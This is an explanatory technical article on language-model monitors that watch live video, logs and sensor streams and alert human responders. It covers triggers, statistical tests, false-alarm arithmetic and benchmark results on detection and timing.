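# Language-model monitors that watch live data and alert human operators

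## From an event to a human decision: the parts of the system

A language-model monitor is software that watches a live stream of data, uses a large language model to interpret it, and alerts a person when something needs a decision. The stream can be camera video, computer logs, sensor readings, security alerts or conversations. A large language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and responds to instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language model also takes images or video frames as input. The responder is the person who receives the alert and has to decide or act.

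A household smoke detector compares one measurement with a fixed limit and sounds a horn if the measurement crosses it. In a language-model monitor, the model replaces that comparison, which is only one step in a process that starts with an event and ends, ideally, with a person responding to it.

### A fire alert in six steps

Intel's *Live Video Alert Agent* is a sample application that uses a vision-language model to monitor security camera video. According to Intel's *Get Started* guide, a user sets up a fire alert by naming it, typing a question such as "Is there fire or smoke?" and choosing the actions to take if the answer is yes.

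The system first samples the video, because a camera delivers far more frames a second than the model needs or the owner wants to pay for. Intel's *How It Works* describes software that passes on the latest frame at a set interval without fully decoding the others. Anything that starts and ends between two samples never reaches the model. The model also receives nothing while a camera is offline. After a dropped connection, the software tries to reconnect in two seconds, then at growing intervals of up to thirty seconds.

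Many systems next use a trigger, a rule or small model that takes little compute and determines when to call the language model. Intel's application has no trigger and sends every sampled frame to the model. The chip maker NVIDIA offers both arrangements. Its *Real-Time Alert Workflow* samples frames continuously, while its *Alerts Microservice* can also take short clips selected by simpler video analysis and use a vision-language model to confirm or classify them. In the second arrangement, an object detector runs first, then software turns the detected movements into candidate alerts, which go to the vision-language model. If the trigger misses an event, a better language model cannot recover it.

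In the third step, the software sends the frame and the user's question to the model, which returns YES or NO and a short reason. A sample output in Intel's *API Reference* gives YES with the reason "One person visible in frame".

Triage then determines whether to close an alert, keep it or pass it to a person, and how urgently. Intel uses a cooldown to suppress repeats of the same alert and a counter to track consecutive YES answers. In the example configuration, the first YES triggers a log entry and a snapshot, and only the third in a row triggers the tools that send a message outside the system. A single NO resets the counter. If the software samples a frame every ten seconds, the third YES comes twenty seconds after the first, which may come ten seconds after the flames become visible. So half a minute can pass before the system sends a message, plus the model's processing time.

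Delivery, the fifth step, carries the message to the responder. Intel's application shows alerts on a browser dashboard and can send them to other systems, such as through a webhook (an automatic web request). A separate dispatch service sends the alerts. According to Intel's *How It Works* for that service, it either uses a fixed list of tools or has a second language model choose them. If a second model chooses the tools, its error can stop an alert that the first model got right.

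The last part is human action. Many alerting systems ask responders to acknowledge that they have seen an alert and taken it on, because a message can appear on a screen without anyone reading it. Intel's application broadcasts four types of event to its dashboard: the initial state, each analysis result, each alert with the tools it triggered, and a regular signal that keeps the connection open. None of these records an acknowledgement. Whoever installs the software has to arrange for someone to respond, such as a guard who sees the message, believes it and calls the fire brigade.

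### What the language model adds and what it costs

A camera system can detect fire without a language model. Early systems classified pixels by colour, but changes in brightness and shadows can cause them to raise false alarms (*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, 2026). The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) applies five tests to each suspected flame or plume. Its confidence must reach 0.40 for fire or 0.55 for smoke, where clouds, steam and grey surfaces cause more mistakes. The suspect region must cover between 0.3% and 85% of the frame, have a plausible colour and persist over several frames. A cooldown then holds back repeat alerts from the same spot. An engineer can look up these numbers and find out which test a missed fire failed.

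All five tests, though, are about fire and smoke. The most obvious advantage of a vision-language model is that its user can watch for something else, such as a worker without a safety vest, by typing another question. Otherwise, the developer needs another trained detector.

Context also matters, because water vapour at the scene of a fire looks like smoke and a warm-toned bulb can look like a flame. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) use such cases in *SAFIRE* to argue that a system must consider the whole scene, including hoses, fire engines or a stage. It is less clear whether current models do this well enough. On average, ten openly available models answered 61.9% of SAFIRE's multiple-choice questions correctly. They did well at noticing whether people were present (90%) and badly at spatial relations (43%). A human check found that 87.1% of a sample of the questions were correctly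 annotated, so some of the shortfall comes from errors in the test. The test also uses still images and does not measure how often a live system would raise a false alarm.

The written reason helps the responder, who can check "smoke rising behind the left container" against the picture in a few seconds. But the same model writes the reason, and a mistaken YES can come with a plausible one.

Delay depends mostly on the design of the system around the model. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) ran four vision-language models of about seven billion parameters on surveillance footage of thirteen kinds of crime and accident, sampling one frame a second and asking only for a yes or no. The models' processing times work out to roughly 0.1 to 0.35 seconds a frame. Longer answers, repeated calls after failures, and rules that wait for several positive frames raise the total delay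 to seconds or tens of seconds.

The same figures determine the running cost. A hundred cameras, each needing a judgement every ten seconds, require ten judgements a second. If each judgement takes 0.35 seconds and each copy of the model makes one at a time, four copies must run day and night. A monitor that shares a data stream with other software can also slow that software down. Bhat, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *AgileLog*, tested language-model agents on Kafka, a widely used system for streaming data, and found that the agents made the average delay in its ordinary work 14 times higher and the 99th-percentile delay 130 times higher.

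The errors are the hardest drawback to plan for, because they vary with things that should not matter and an installer could hardly predict them from a model's description. One of the models in the VESSI experiment, LLaVA-1.5, returned "uncertain" for 80% of frames when asked whether the frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime. With that wording it found 17% of the frames with a visible event, against an average of 41% over all three wordings. A larger model can also miss more. *SmokeBench* (Qi, Li and Barnes, 2025) tested models on pictures from fixed wildfire cameras in California, and found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL recognised smoke in 38% of the images that contained it, while the 32-billion version recognised it in only 24%.

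### Where people use such monitors

The use described so far is video surveillance. NVIDIA lists traffic collisions, equipment malfunctions and safety hazards among the events its workflow covers. In security operations, the monitor mostly reads alerts from other software, such as intrusion detectors and mail filters, and passes the suspicious ones to an analyst. In IT operations, it reads server logs and error messages and calls the engineer on duty. Bhat and colleagues describe similar agents that search commercial data streams for inappropriate images or signs of fraud.

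Industrial plants have relied on fixed rules for decades, and published work with language models is still near the laboratory stage. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system with a monitoring and diagnostic agent, used on a small test line that winds material from one roll to another. Any control change a model proposed had to pass a simulation first, and people kept oversight. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation of the approach.

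In patient monitoring, the stream contains vital signs and clinical notes, and a nurse or doctor responds to the alerts. A monitor on emergency calls follows the conversation live and can point out a danger sign to the call-taker. In outbreak detection, the stream contains news reports and clinic records, which an epidemiologist then has to check.

Chat services monitor conversations for signs that a user is in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets a user name an adult to be notified, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of trained reviewers examines the case. The contact receives a brief message, without a transcript, only if the reviewers also find a serious safety concern. IT Brief New Zealand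 reports that OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always match what the person is going through.

### Misses, false alerts and the time budget

The time budget is the time from the start of an event to the last moment when action still helps, and all six steps have to fit into it. An hour's delay may be acceptable for one kind of event and too long for another. A real event counts as a miss if no responder receives an alert before the budget runs out, even if one arrives later.

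Detecting a fire is most helpful early on, when there is the least smoke to see. Qi and colleagues sorted their smoke images into five equal groups by plume size. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised smoke in 53% of the images with the smallest plumes and 93% of those with the largest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised it in 44% and 88%. Newer models have replaced both and may well have higher detection rates.

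A false alert is one raised when no event of the watched kind has occurred. Recall is the share of real events that the system detects, and precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events. A system can have very high recall and still have very low precision. When events are rare, false alerts on even a small fraction of the ordinary data are usually enough to make precision that low.

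Take 100 cameras, each with one judgement every ten seconds. That makes 8,640 judgements per camera and 864,000 in total per day. Suppose that the model wrongly reports a fire in only 0.01% of them, that one real fire a day occurs somewhere on the site, and that the system detects 90% of fires. Then:

precision = (events × recall) ÷ (events × recall + judgements × false-alert rate) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 86.4) ≈ 1%

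The monitor raises about 86 false alerts a day and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Perfect recall would hardly change this, since it would only raise the 0.9 to 1. For an alert to be as likely real as false, the false-alert rate would have to drop to about one in a million judgements. These figures assume one fire a day, which is a lot. At one a month, precision falls to about 0.03%.

The assumed 0.01% is also lower than any rate Cavasin and colleagues measured. They ran the same four models on 50 ordinary videos that contained none of the thirteen kinds of event, and separately checked 5,909 frames from the crime videos by hand. The last column of the table applies their rates for ordinary footage to the 864,000 judgements.

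| Model | "Yes" on frames with a visible event | "Yes" on ordinary footage | False "yes" answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 0.07% | about 600 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 1.4% | about 12,400 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 17% | about 148,000 |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 42% | about 362,000 |

These models are small and none is newer than 2025, and a stronger one may do much better. The table still shows a trade-off, in which each model that caught more events also raised more false alarms.

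Real counts will differ from these products because consecutive frames are not independent. A lamp that causes a false yes in one frame will still be there ten seconds later and may cause another. InstructBLIP returned yes for 42% of the ordinary frames, yet 38% of the combinations of video and question contained no yes. If the errors had been independent, almost every combination would have contained at least one. The 86 false judgements in the example could therefore all come from a single lamp in about fourteen minutes, and a cooldown might merge them into one alert. They could also come from 86 different places and send the responder many separate alerts, even though the daily average of false judgements would be the same.

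Misses cluster in the same way, which matters more. Qwen2.5-VL returned yes for a quarter of the frames in which a person could see the event. The crime videos averaged about 128 sampled frames, and the event was visible in some 40% of the hand-checked frames, so the model had around fifty chances per video. If those chances were independent, it would almost never miss a whole video, but it never returned yes for about a third of the videos. In some of these, the crime may be hard to see or off camera, but a gap that wide also suggests that when the model misses a scene once, it tends to miss it again ten seconds later. Testers therefore can't calculate a monitor's recall for fires from its accuracy on single frames. They have to count whole fires, including the ones the monitor reported too late.

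## Choosing which moments the language model examines

A language model can take several seconds to examine one observation, while a sensor may deliver a new one every second. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, Wang (2026) had two models diagnose readings from jet engines. MiniMax-M2.5, which runs in the cloud, took 14.4 seconds per diagnosis, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B took 4.5 seconds on a local machine. Running continuously, one diagnosis at a time, MiniMax-M2.5 could finish 6,000 a day and Llama-3.1-8B 19,200, while a single sensor that reports once a second delivers 86,400 readings a day.

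More hardware helps, but it is expensive. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen family on live video, using one H200, a data-centre graphics processor from NVIDIA. Each second, the processor handled 2.5 to 4.4 seconds of silent video, or 1.4 to 1.8 seconds of video with speech. At those rates, a hundred silent cameras would need roughly 23 to 40 processors. These figures already include a quick filter that means the model doesn't have to reason about every frame. Calling the model less often also reduces the slowdown that Bhat and colleagues measured for other users of a shared stream.

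Two-stage systems therefore use a fast model to score everything, and the trigger calls the language model only when the scores look bad enough.

### A running risk and a threshold

In Wang's system, a small neural network processes every set of engine readings, predicts how much life the engine has left and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Software then computes an anomaly score, a measure of how far the engine has moved from the behaviour the network learned as normal. The system uses these scores to calculate a risk R. When R reaches a threshold θ, the system sends a window of recent history to the language model and asks for a diagnosis.

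The simplest version looks at each reading separately. A running risk carries some of the past over:

R_t = γR_(t−1) + r_t

Here r_t is the risk in the current reading, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old risk that remains. If γ = 0.9, θ = 5 and R starts at zero, a single reading with a risk of 6 triggers a call at once. A steady risk of 1 takes R to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and past 5 at the seventh reading. A steady risk of 0.4 never triggers a call, because R levels off at 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4.

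With these settings, a fault that adds less than 0.5 to R per reading will never reach the language model, however long it lasts. Raising γ to 0.99, the value Wang used for one trigger, lowers that limit to 0.05. But R then takes about 69 readings to halve after a false alarm, instead of about seven.

### Two classical tests

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in one direction:

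S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

z_t is the number of standard deviations by which the reading lies above its normal average, and k is a slack that absorbs ordinary variation. The test triggers when S_t exceeds a limit h. Wang used k = 0.5 and h = 5.

The sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two hypotheses: "normal" and "fault". For each reading it adds the logarithm of how much more probable that reading would be under a fault:

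L_t = L_(t−1) + ln(p_fault(x_t) ÷ p_normal(x_t))

It decides for "fault" when L reaches ln((1 − β) ÷ α) and for "normal" when L falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α)), where α is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and β the tolerated chance of overlooking a fault. Wang's values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, put the limits at 2.89 and −2.25. If readings follow a normal distribution and a fault raises them by exactly one standard deviation, each reading adds z_t − 0.5 to L, the same amount that CUSUM adds with k = 0.5. That makes it easy to run both on the same eight readings:

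| Reading | z_t | CUSUM sum S | SPRT sum L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.5: triggers |
| 8 | 1.8 | 6.0: triggers | |

No single reading is more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal, so an alarm with a fixed limit of three standard deviations would never have gone off. The SPRT triggers earlier here only because its limit is lower.

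The two tests behave differently over long quiet periods. The SPRT is designed to reach a decision and stop, so a monitor has to restart it after every "normal". If it kept adding, an hour of ordinary readings would drive L far below zero, and readings from a real fault would first have to bring it back up to zero. CUSUM avoids this because its sum cannot go below zero.

CUSUM still produces false triggers. If readings are independent and normally distributed, Wang's settings give one about every 940 readings, or about every quarter of an hour at one reading a second. A lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about ten readings to detect on average. A false trigger uses a model call but doesn't have to disturb anyone, so a designer can tolerate far more false triggers than false alerts to operators.

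Both tests also depend on a baseline of normal readings. Wang's versions took theirs from the first 30 readings, so the baseline would be wrong if the machine was already faulty when the monitor started.

### How the triggers did on engine data

Wang compared six triggers on C-MAPSS, a public NASA data set of simulated jet engines that run until they fail. The table gives the average number of model calls and the "regret", the extra cost compared with the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight.

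| Trigger | What it tracks | Model calls | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered | Distance of the network's internal state from normal | 152 | 847 |
| CUSUM | Sum of deviations | 31 | 1,203 |
| SPRT | Evidence for a fault against normal operation | 189 | 624 |
| Optimal stopping | Running risk, as in the formula for R_t | 98 | 412 |
| Bayesian | Probability of an anomaly, given the readings so far | 105 | 392 |
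| Adaptive | Risk, with a threshold that moves with the data | 112 | 358 |

CUSUM made the fewest calls to the model and had the highest regret, so making few calls is poor evidence that a trigger is good. Most of these triggers ran on default settings, though, which can perform very badly. In a separate test, the event-triggered rule called the model on 20% of readings and still missed 80% of the critical ones, about the same as calling it on a random 20% of readings. In Wang's study, a critical reading is missed if the trigger doesn't call the model for it, even if a person hears of the fault later.

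The trigger's performance depended heavily on how the risk was calculated. With the anomaly score alone, the trigger had to call the model on 6.2% of readings to keep misses under 5%. Adding the network's uncertainty to the score raised the call rate to 25%. A formula trained to combine the signals failed completely because its training data contained too few critical events. Calling the model on 5% of readings, at fixed intervals or at random, detected almost nothing.

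A trigger that adjusted its threshold to recent anomaly and uncertainty levels performed well, with a miss rate of 3.2% while calling the model on 8.9% of readings. As Wang describes the procedure, however, the threshold changes only after a model call, so a missed event does not lead to a correction. A threshold that has drifted too high could stay there for a long time without anyone noticing.

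Wang also ran a test on network traffic, where 16.9% of the connections were attacks. The CUSUM version sent 2.4% of connections to the language model, so at least six in seven attacks never reached it. The test's good F1 score of 0.91 (F1 combines precision and recall) must therefore come mostly from the fast model.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compares timed checks with checks triggered by changes in a page's text. Models performed 100 tasks on simulated websites, such as watching a share until it reached a certain price. In one version, the model chose how long to wait before it looked again. In the other, ordinary software compared the page's text with its starting state once a second and called the model only when something new had changed.

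With this trigger, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks at a median cost of $0.23, compared with 68% at $1.17 with timed checks. The gap grew when the researchers lengthened the tasks to as long as 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 then completed 69% at $0.48 with the trigger and 56% at $4.65 with timed checks. This model reacted faster with timed checks, with a median reaction time of 39 seconds in the long tasks, compared with 55 seconds with the trigger. But timed checks also gave it more chances to end its watch wrongly. In the 20 ten-minute tasks where the awaited event never came, it did so six times with timed checks and once with the trigger.

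The trigger did worse than timed checks on tasks that required some action, such as opening a chat to see whether a message had an attachment. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of those tasks with the trigger and 60% with timed checks, and the two weaker models in the test also did worse with the trigger. This is probably because the trigger compares the text of an open page, so it cannot detect changes on a page that nobody has opened.

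### What the language model did with the moments it got

Wang's triggers also called real language models, which produced 1,600 diagnoses. A scoring program rated 92.9% of them well grounded, meaning they scored at least 0.75 out of 1. It gave 0.25 for each of four features: two or more sensor values in the text, a list of key indicators, a severity that fits the anomaly score, and a stated confidence between 0.1 and 0.99. A diagnosis can therefore score 0.75 with the wrong severity, although Wang writes that a score this high requires the right severity. The program also did not check whether the diagnosis named the right fault. So the 92.9% mostly shows that the models followed the requested form.

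The runs with MiniMax-M2.5 also called the model on fewer than 0.5% of readings. That is far below the 6.2% that the best risk measure needed to keep misses under 5%, so the model may never have received most of the critical readings.

In 20 cases, the language model rated the severity low or medium even though the anomaly score was above 2, which Wang treats as a strong anomaly. The real number may be higher, because Wang also reports 99 severity mismatches among the poorly rated diagnoses, defines them the same way, and doesn't explain how the 20 differ from the 99. Even 20 in 1,600 is worrying, because the fast model had detected the problem and the language model then underrated it.

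Wang proposes that the software escalate automatically whenever the score is above 2 and the model assigns low severity. This would catch many such errors, but it would also escalate some of the false alarms that the model is meant to close. The model's stated confidence seems to be a weak guide to which diagnoses to trust. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence was higher than MiniMax-M2.5's (0.81 against 0.69), but it received lower ratings (0.875 against 0.960).

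The 14.4-second wait can also grow if calls queue. Wang's triggers wait five readings between calls. On a stream with one reading a second, a persistent fault could cause a call every five seconds, almost three times as fast as MiniMax-M2.5 can process them one at a time. The twelfth call, made 55 seconds after the first, would take almost two minutes to return. Running calls in parallel or dropping those overtaken by newer ones would avoid the queue. Wang explicitly leaves queueing out of the study.

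### A bound on misses that fails for rare events

Wang also proves a limit on how much a trigger can miss. It applies to a trigger that uses an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1, and the score has to behave like a probability. Among all readings with the score u, the share of critical ones may differ from u by at most ε (epsilon). The trigger calls the language model when u is above θ. Every reading it leaves out has a score of θ or less, so at most a share θ + ε of those readings can be critical. It follows that:

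P(critical and not triggered) ≤ θ + ε

With θ = 1% and a perfectly calibrated score (ε = 0), no more than 1% of all readings can be both critical and unexamined. That seems strict, but an operator wants to know what share of the critical readings go unexamined. To get this, divide by p, the share of readings that are critical:

P(not triggered, given critical) ≤ (θ + ε) ÷ p

If 0.1% of readings are critical, the bound is 0.01 ÷ 0.001 = 10, or 1,000%. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the bound rules out nothing. For example, a fast model that gives every reading a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated and satisfies the bound, but its scores never exceed the 1% threshold, so the trigger misses every event.

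To guarantee that at most 10% of critical readings go unexamined, θ and ε together would have to stay below 0.01%. The lowest calibration error Wang measured was 6.1%. This was an average, and the bound requires the worst-case error, which must be at least as large. Even with an error of 6.1%, the bound would be informative only where more than 6.1% of readings are critical. The bound also covers only the uncertainty score, while the best trigger in the experiments used the anomaly score. For rare events, a trigger's miss rate has to be measured in trials with real or staged events.

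### Models that keep reading while they reason

In the designs described so far, the language model finishes examining one moment before it starts on the next. AsyncLLM, built by Yakushev and colleagues, lets the model keep reading while it reasons. It runs several processes of the same model side by side with shared memory. The first quickly judges whether each new piece of the stream deserves attention. The second reasons continuously, taking in new material as it arrives, and the third checks whether that reasoning contains a finding to report. The researchers also use this design to decide when a video model should speak.

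Yakushev and colleagues tested it on 34 log-monitoring tasks from the benchmark in *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In each task, an application runs, usually with a hidden problem such as a memory leak, and the model has to name the kind of problem. They delivered the logs in real time, in pieces of up to one second or 1,024 characters. They compared four designs, each with two Qwen models, one with 35 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. "Log passed" is the average share of the log that had been delivered when the model answered.

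| Design | Correct, 35B | Log passed, 35B | Correct, 9B | Log passed, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the whole log | 62% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| May answer after any piece | 47% | 59% | 44% | 61% |
| Skip pieces that look unimportant | 26% | 66% | 9% | 78% |
| AsyncLLM | 56% | 55% | 41% | 45% |

AsyncLLM answered about halfway through the log and scored roughly six percentage points lower than waiting for the end. With 34 tasks, that is a difference of two tasks for each model, too few to establish a real loss. The larger model's advantage over the design that may answer after any piece is only three tasks. The time saving is clearer, although the average seems to include wrong answers, and quick wrong answers also make a system look fast.

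Yakushev and colleagues report processing time in forward passes, which are single steps of computation, so that the result does not depend on the hardware. The larger model needed 8,452 passes when it waited for the whole log and 3,837 with AsyncLLM. At the speeds they measured on an H200, those passes would take roughly 88 and 45 seconds. The researchers do not report the delay between the start of a fault and the answer.

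In the third row of the table, the language model itself served as the trigger and decided which pieces to skip, and accuracy collapsed. This result should worry anyone who plans a two-stage system. It may be partly because a memory leak appears only when the model compares several pieces that each look harmless. But AsyncLLM has a similar filter and did much better, so something else must also have contributed. The researchers do not explain the difference.

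All these results depended on one extra paragraph in the instructions, which told the model to consider only resource problems and to reason briefly enough to keep up with the stream. Without that paragraph, the larger model reasoned at length about unrelated issues, fell behind the logs and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right.

On an H200, this model produces about 96 tokens (word fragments) a second. If a new piece of log arrives every second and the model writes 300 tokens about each, it needs a little over three seconds per piece, even ignoring reading time. After five minutes, it is more than ten minutes of work behind. Its diagnosis may still be correct, but the situation it describes will have changed long before. AsyncLLM lets the model take in new material while it reasons, but the reasoning still has to fit in the time available, and its version of the task used the same extra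 paragraph.

### What gets lost between samples and in memory

Tang and colleagues originally gave the models a harder job, in which they had to fetch the system's readings themselves with command-line tools. The best of the 2025 systems they tested solved about a fifth of the monitoring tasks. Newer models have overtaken those systems, but their errors are still instructive. In 37% of the failures, the model took a single reading when it should have kept watching. In another 11%, it kept watching but checked only every 10 to 60 seconds, and missed short spikes in processor load.

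If an event lasts d seconds and the monitor takes a sample every D seconds, the chance of sampling the event is d ÷ D, as long as d is smaller than D. A three-second spike has a 30% chance of being sampled when samples are ten seconds apart and a 5% chance when they are a minute apart. Repeated sampling doesn't always help. If a faulty job starts on every full minute and runs for three seconds, a monitor that samples at 30 seconds past each minute will always miss it. Choosing a random moment within each minute gives a 5% chance of catching the job each time, and a better than even chance of catching it at least once in 14 minutes.

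How software summarises the readings between samples also matters. If processor load is 20% for 57 seconds and 100% for three, the average for the minute is 24%, which looks ordinary, but the maximum is 100%. A fast first stage that reads everything can pass on both numbers with almost no extra computation.

A model can also lose observations after it has read them, because its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Tang and colleagues allowed up to 256,000 tokens. At about four characters a token, a log that produces 1,024 characters a second fills that in roughly 17 minutes. Their artificial faults took 5 to 15 minutes to show, and the researchers found that the constant flow of readings could fill the window before any problem was visible. The models also tended to keep analysing old readings and stop looking at new ones.

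Dropping the oldest text makes room for new data, but it also removes the earlier readings a model needs to notice a slow change. For example, a program that leaks one megabyte of memory a minute grows by 17 megabytes in 17 minutes, which normal ups and downs can easily hide, but by 1,440 megabytes in a day. A model that sees only the last 17 minutes may judge every window as normal until the machine runs out of memory.

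Maldaner and colleagues tested a mild form of this. Some of their tasks asked for an alert when a post reached 100 likes. Others asked for one when it had gained 100 more, so the model had to remember the starting value. With the change trigger, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 50% on the first kind of task to 23% on the second, and a small Qwen model's fell from 45% to 28%. GPT-5.4's rose from 64% to 77%. Newer models can evidently remember a number for ten minutes, but most monitors have to run for months.

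The simplest remedy is to store the starting value outside the model and include it in every call. This works for quantities that someone thought of beforehand. To retain other information, some video systems that Yakushev and colleagues describe keep a few recent frames and compress earlier ones into text. The compression has to happen before anyone knows what will matter, so if a van looked ordinary when it parked at nine in the morning, the text may no longer mention it when it becomes important that afternoon.

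## Deciding that an event has happened and when to report it

Once a moment reaches the language model, the model has to judge whether the awaited event has happened. A standing instruction, such as "Tell me when the water boils", comes before the event, so the model has only the frames received so far. At every step it must choose whether to respond or stay silent, and it can't take back a response that came too early. Most video models learned a different task, in which they receive a finished recording and a question, such as "When does the water boil?", and answer once, with all the frames available for comparison.

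A model that decides once a second whether to respond makes 600 decisions in ten minutes of video. If it is watching for a pot to boil, and the pot boils once, it should respond once and stay silent the other 599 times. It can fail by responding to the first bubbles, responding after the pot has boiled over, repeating the message every second, or staying silent throughout.

Placing events in time is hard even with the whole video. In *BLIP-Live*, Ranasinghe, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write timed responses to instructions about some 187,000 videos. The model received each complete video, although its prompt told it to use only the evidence up to each moment. Human annotators then deleted 41% of its responses and corrected another 12%. They also added about 253,000 responses that it had missed, almost a third of the final set. Annotators made some of the deletions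 because they rejected the instructions as unclear, so not all of the 41% were model errors.

### Four ways to choose between response and silence

Some models use a special token to decide whether to report something. Every second, the model takes in the new frame, the instruction and the conversation so far, and produces a token for either "silence" or "response". After a "response" token, it writes the message.

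Training is difficult because a model that always outputs silence would be right 599 times out of 600 in the example above, so ordinary training pushes it towards never responding. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, give errors different weights: 1.5 for a response marker, 1 for the first silence in a quiet spell and 0.8 for each later silence. They report that raising the weight for later silences from 0.8 to 1 made the model too quiet in tasks such as live commentary. Ranasinghe and colleagues leave most of the repetitive silences out of the training calculation. When they included those silences, their model never responded and scored zero on both test sets.

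A monitor can also fail by reporting the same event repeatedly. To prevent this, Ranasinghe and colleagues train a model to use a third marker, "hold", while an event it has already reported is still going on. Without this marker, one of their models sent 2,840 responses on a set of web videos instead of 978, and the share of useful ones fell from 75% to 26%.

A separate decision module is a smaller model that receives the frames, or the large model's internal representation of them, and returns yes or no. The language model writes a message only after a yes. This resembles the triggers on sensor data described above, except that the module determines when to report. It can respond too early or too late if its threshold is wrong, and it may be too simple to tell a closed box from a sealed one. In a test in *IPIBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Dispider, a system with such a module,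 responded within a second of the event in only 19% of cases. Dispider dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence against the design itself.

Other systems use an outside signal, such as a scene change or a jump in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Li and colleagues built a version that works alongside a language model. When a user gives an instruction, the system writes several short descriptions of the event to watch for. Every second, an embedding model, which turns text and images into comparable lists of numbers, calculates how well the latest frames match each description. The software blocks the language model's response if the match has barely improved since the previous second, and sends a response if the match has jumped but the language model has stayed silent.

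This raised the share of on-time responses from 43% to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 55% to 57% for GPT-5.4. When the signal was used alone, with an embedding model as the only judge, the timing score was 10 to 13 points lower, and the score for recurring events fell by 15.1 points, apparently to zero. Like the sensor triggers, a signal based on change can miss a slow event, such as smoke that gathers over several minutes.

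The last approach is to prompt an ordinary model again at each step. Intel's application does this in the simplest way, sending the same question with every sampled frame and keeping no memory in the model. *SimplePro* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds memory and rules without training the model. Each second, the model receives the four latest frames, some earlier ones, and a list of its previous answers with their times. The prompt specifies whether to report an event once or every time it happens. It also includes instructions not to report a continuing event again and not to respond to mere preparations. For example, a model asked to report when someone has sealed a box should not respond when they only close the flaps. The model may also correct an earlier answer.

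Even with these rules and its own earlier answers in its context, the model produced identical answers in a row, so SimplePro removes the repeats before delivery. Some prompted models tend to respond too early and others too late. Among the wrongly timed responses that Li and colleagues analysed, 93% of Gemini 3 Pro's were early, while 92% of those from the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were late. GPT-5.4's errors were almost evenly split. A fixed delay might therefore improve timing for models that tend to respond early but worsen it for those that tend to respond late.

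Prompting every second also takes time. SimplePro needed 0.53 seconds per decision on an NVIDIA H100 processor, which is fast enough for one camera. Yao and colleagues measured about four seconds per step with a sliding window of recent video, because the software reprocessed the whole window at each step. They cut the delay to under a second by reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the input.

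### Recognising an event and reporting it on time

Researchers test these systems on videos in which people have marked when a response is due. The table lists six such benchmarks and the best results that the 2026 papers report for live operation. The papers tested different models, so the table does not rank the systems.

| Benchmark | Task | On time means | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniPro | Nine tasks on video with sound | Within 3 seconds | F1 of 20.9% (MiniCPM-o 4.5) |
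| IPIBench, timing task | First response to one event | Within 1 second | 57.2% correct (GPT-5.4 with the signal described above) |
| StreamingBench, proactive part | First response to one event | Within 2 seconds | 66.4% correct (SimplePro with 32 billion parameters) |
| OVO-Bench, forward part | Waiting for evidence, or reporting successive events | Within 2 seconds | F1 of 38.9% (SimplePro with 32 billion parameters) |
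| ProactiveVideoQA | Answering as evidence appears | Inside a marked window, with more credit for speed | PAUC-F of 49.1% (BLIP-Live-Qwen) |
| ESTP-Bench, explicit part | Reporting named events in first-person video | Inside a window of 4.8 seconds on average | PAUC-F of 28.8% (BLIP-Live-Qwen) |

People do far better than models where researchers have checked. In IPIBench's timing task, people were right 98% of the time. Li and colleagues run the video from four seconds before the event to four seconds after it, in one-second steps, and count three of the nine steps as correct. Picking a step at random would succeed a third of the time, and several of the models they tested did worse.

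*OmniPro* (2026), from Renmin University of China and Tencent, comes closest to separating recognition from timing. Its tasks include reporting a doorbell, counting the players on a field at every whistle and giving the next step of a recipe. In "probe" mode, software queries the model about the event two to five seconds before it happens and again within three seconds afterwards, and the model must answer correctly both times. In "online" mode, the model receives the instruction once and must respond without further prompting.

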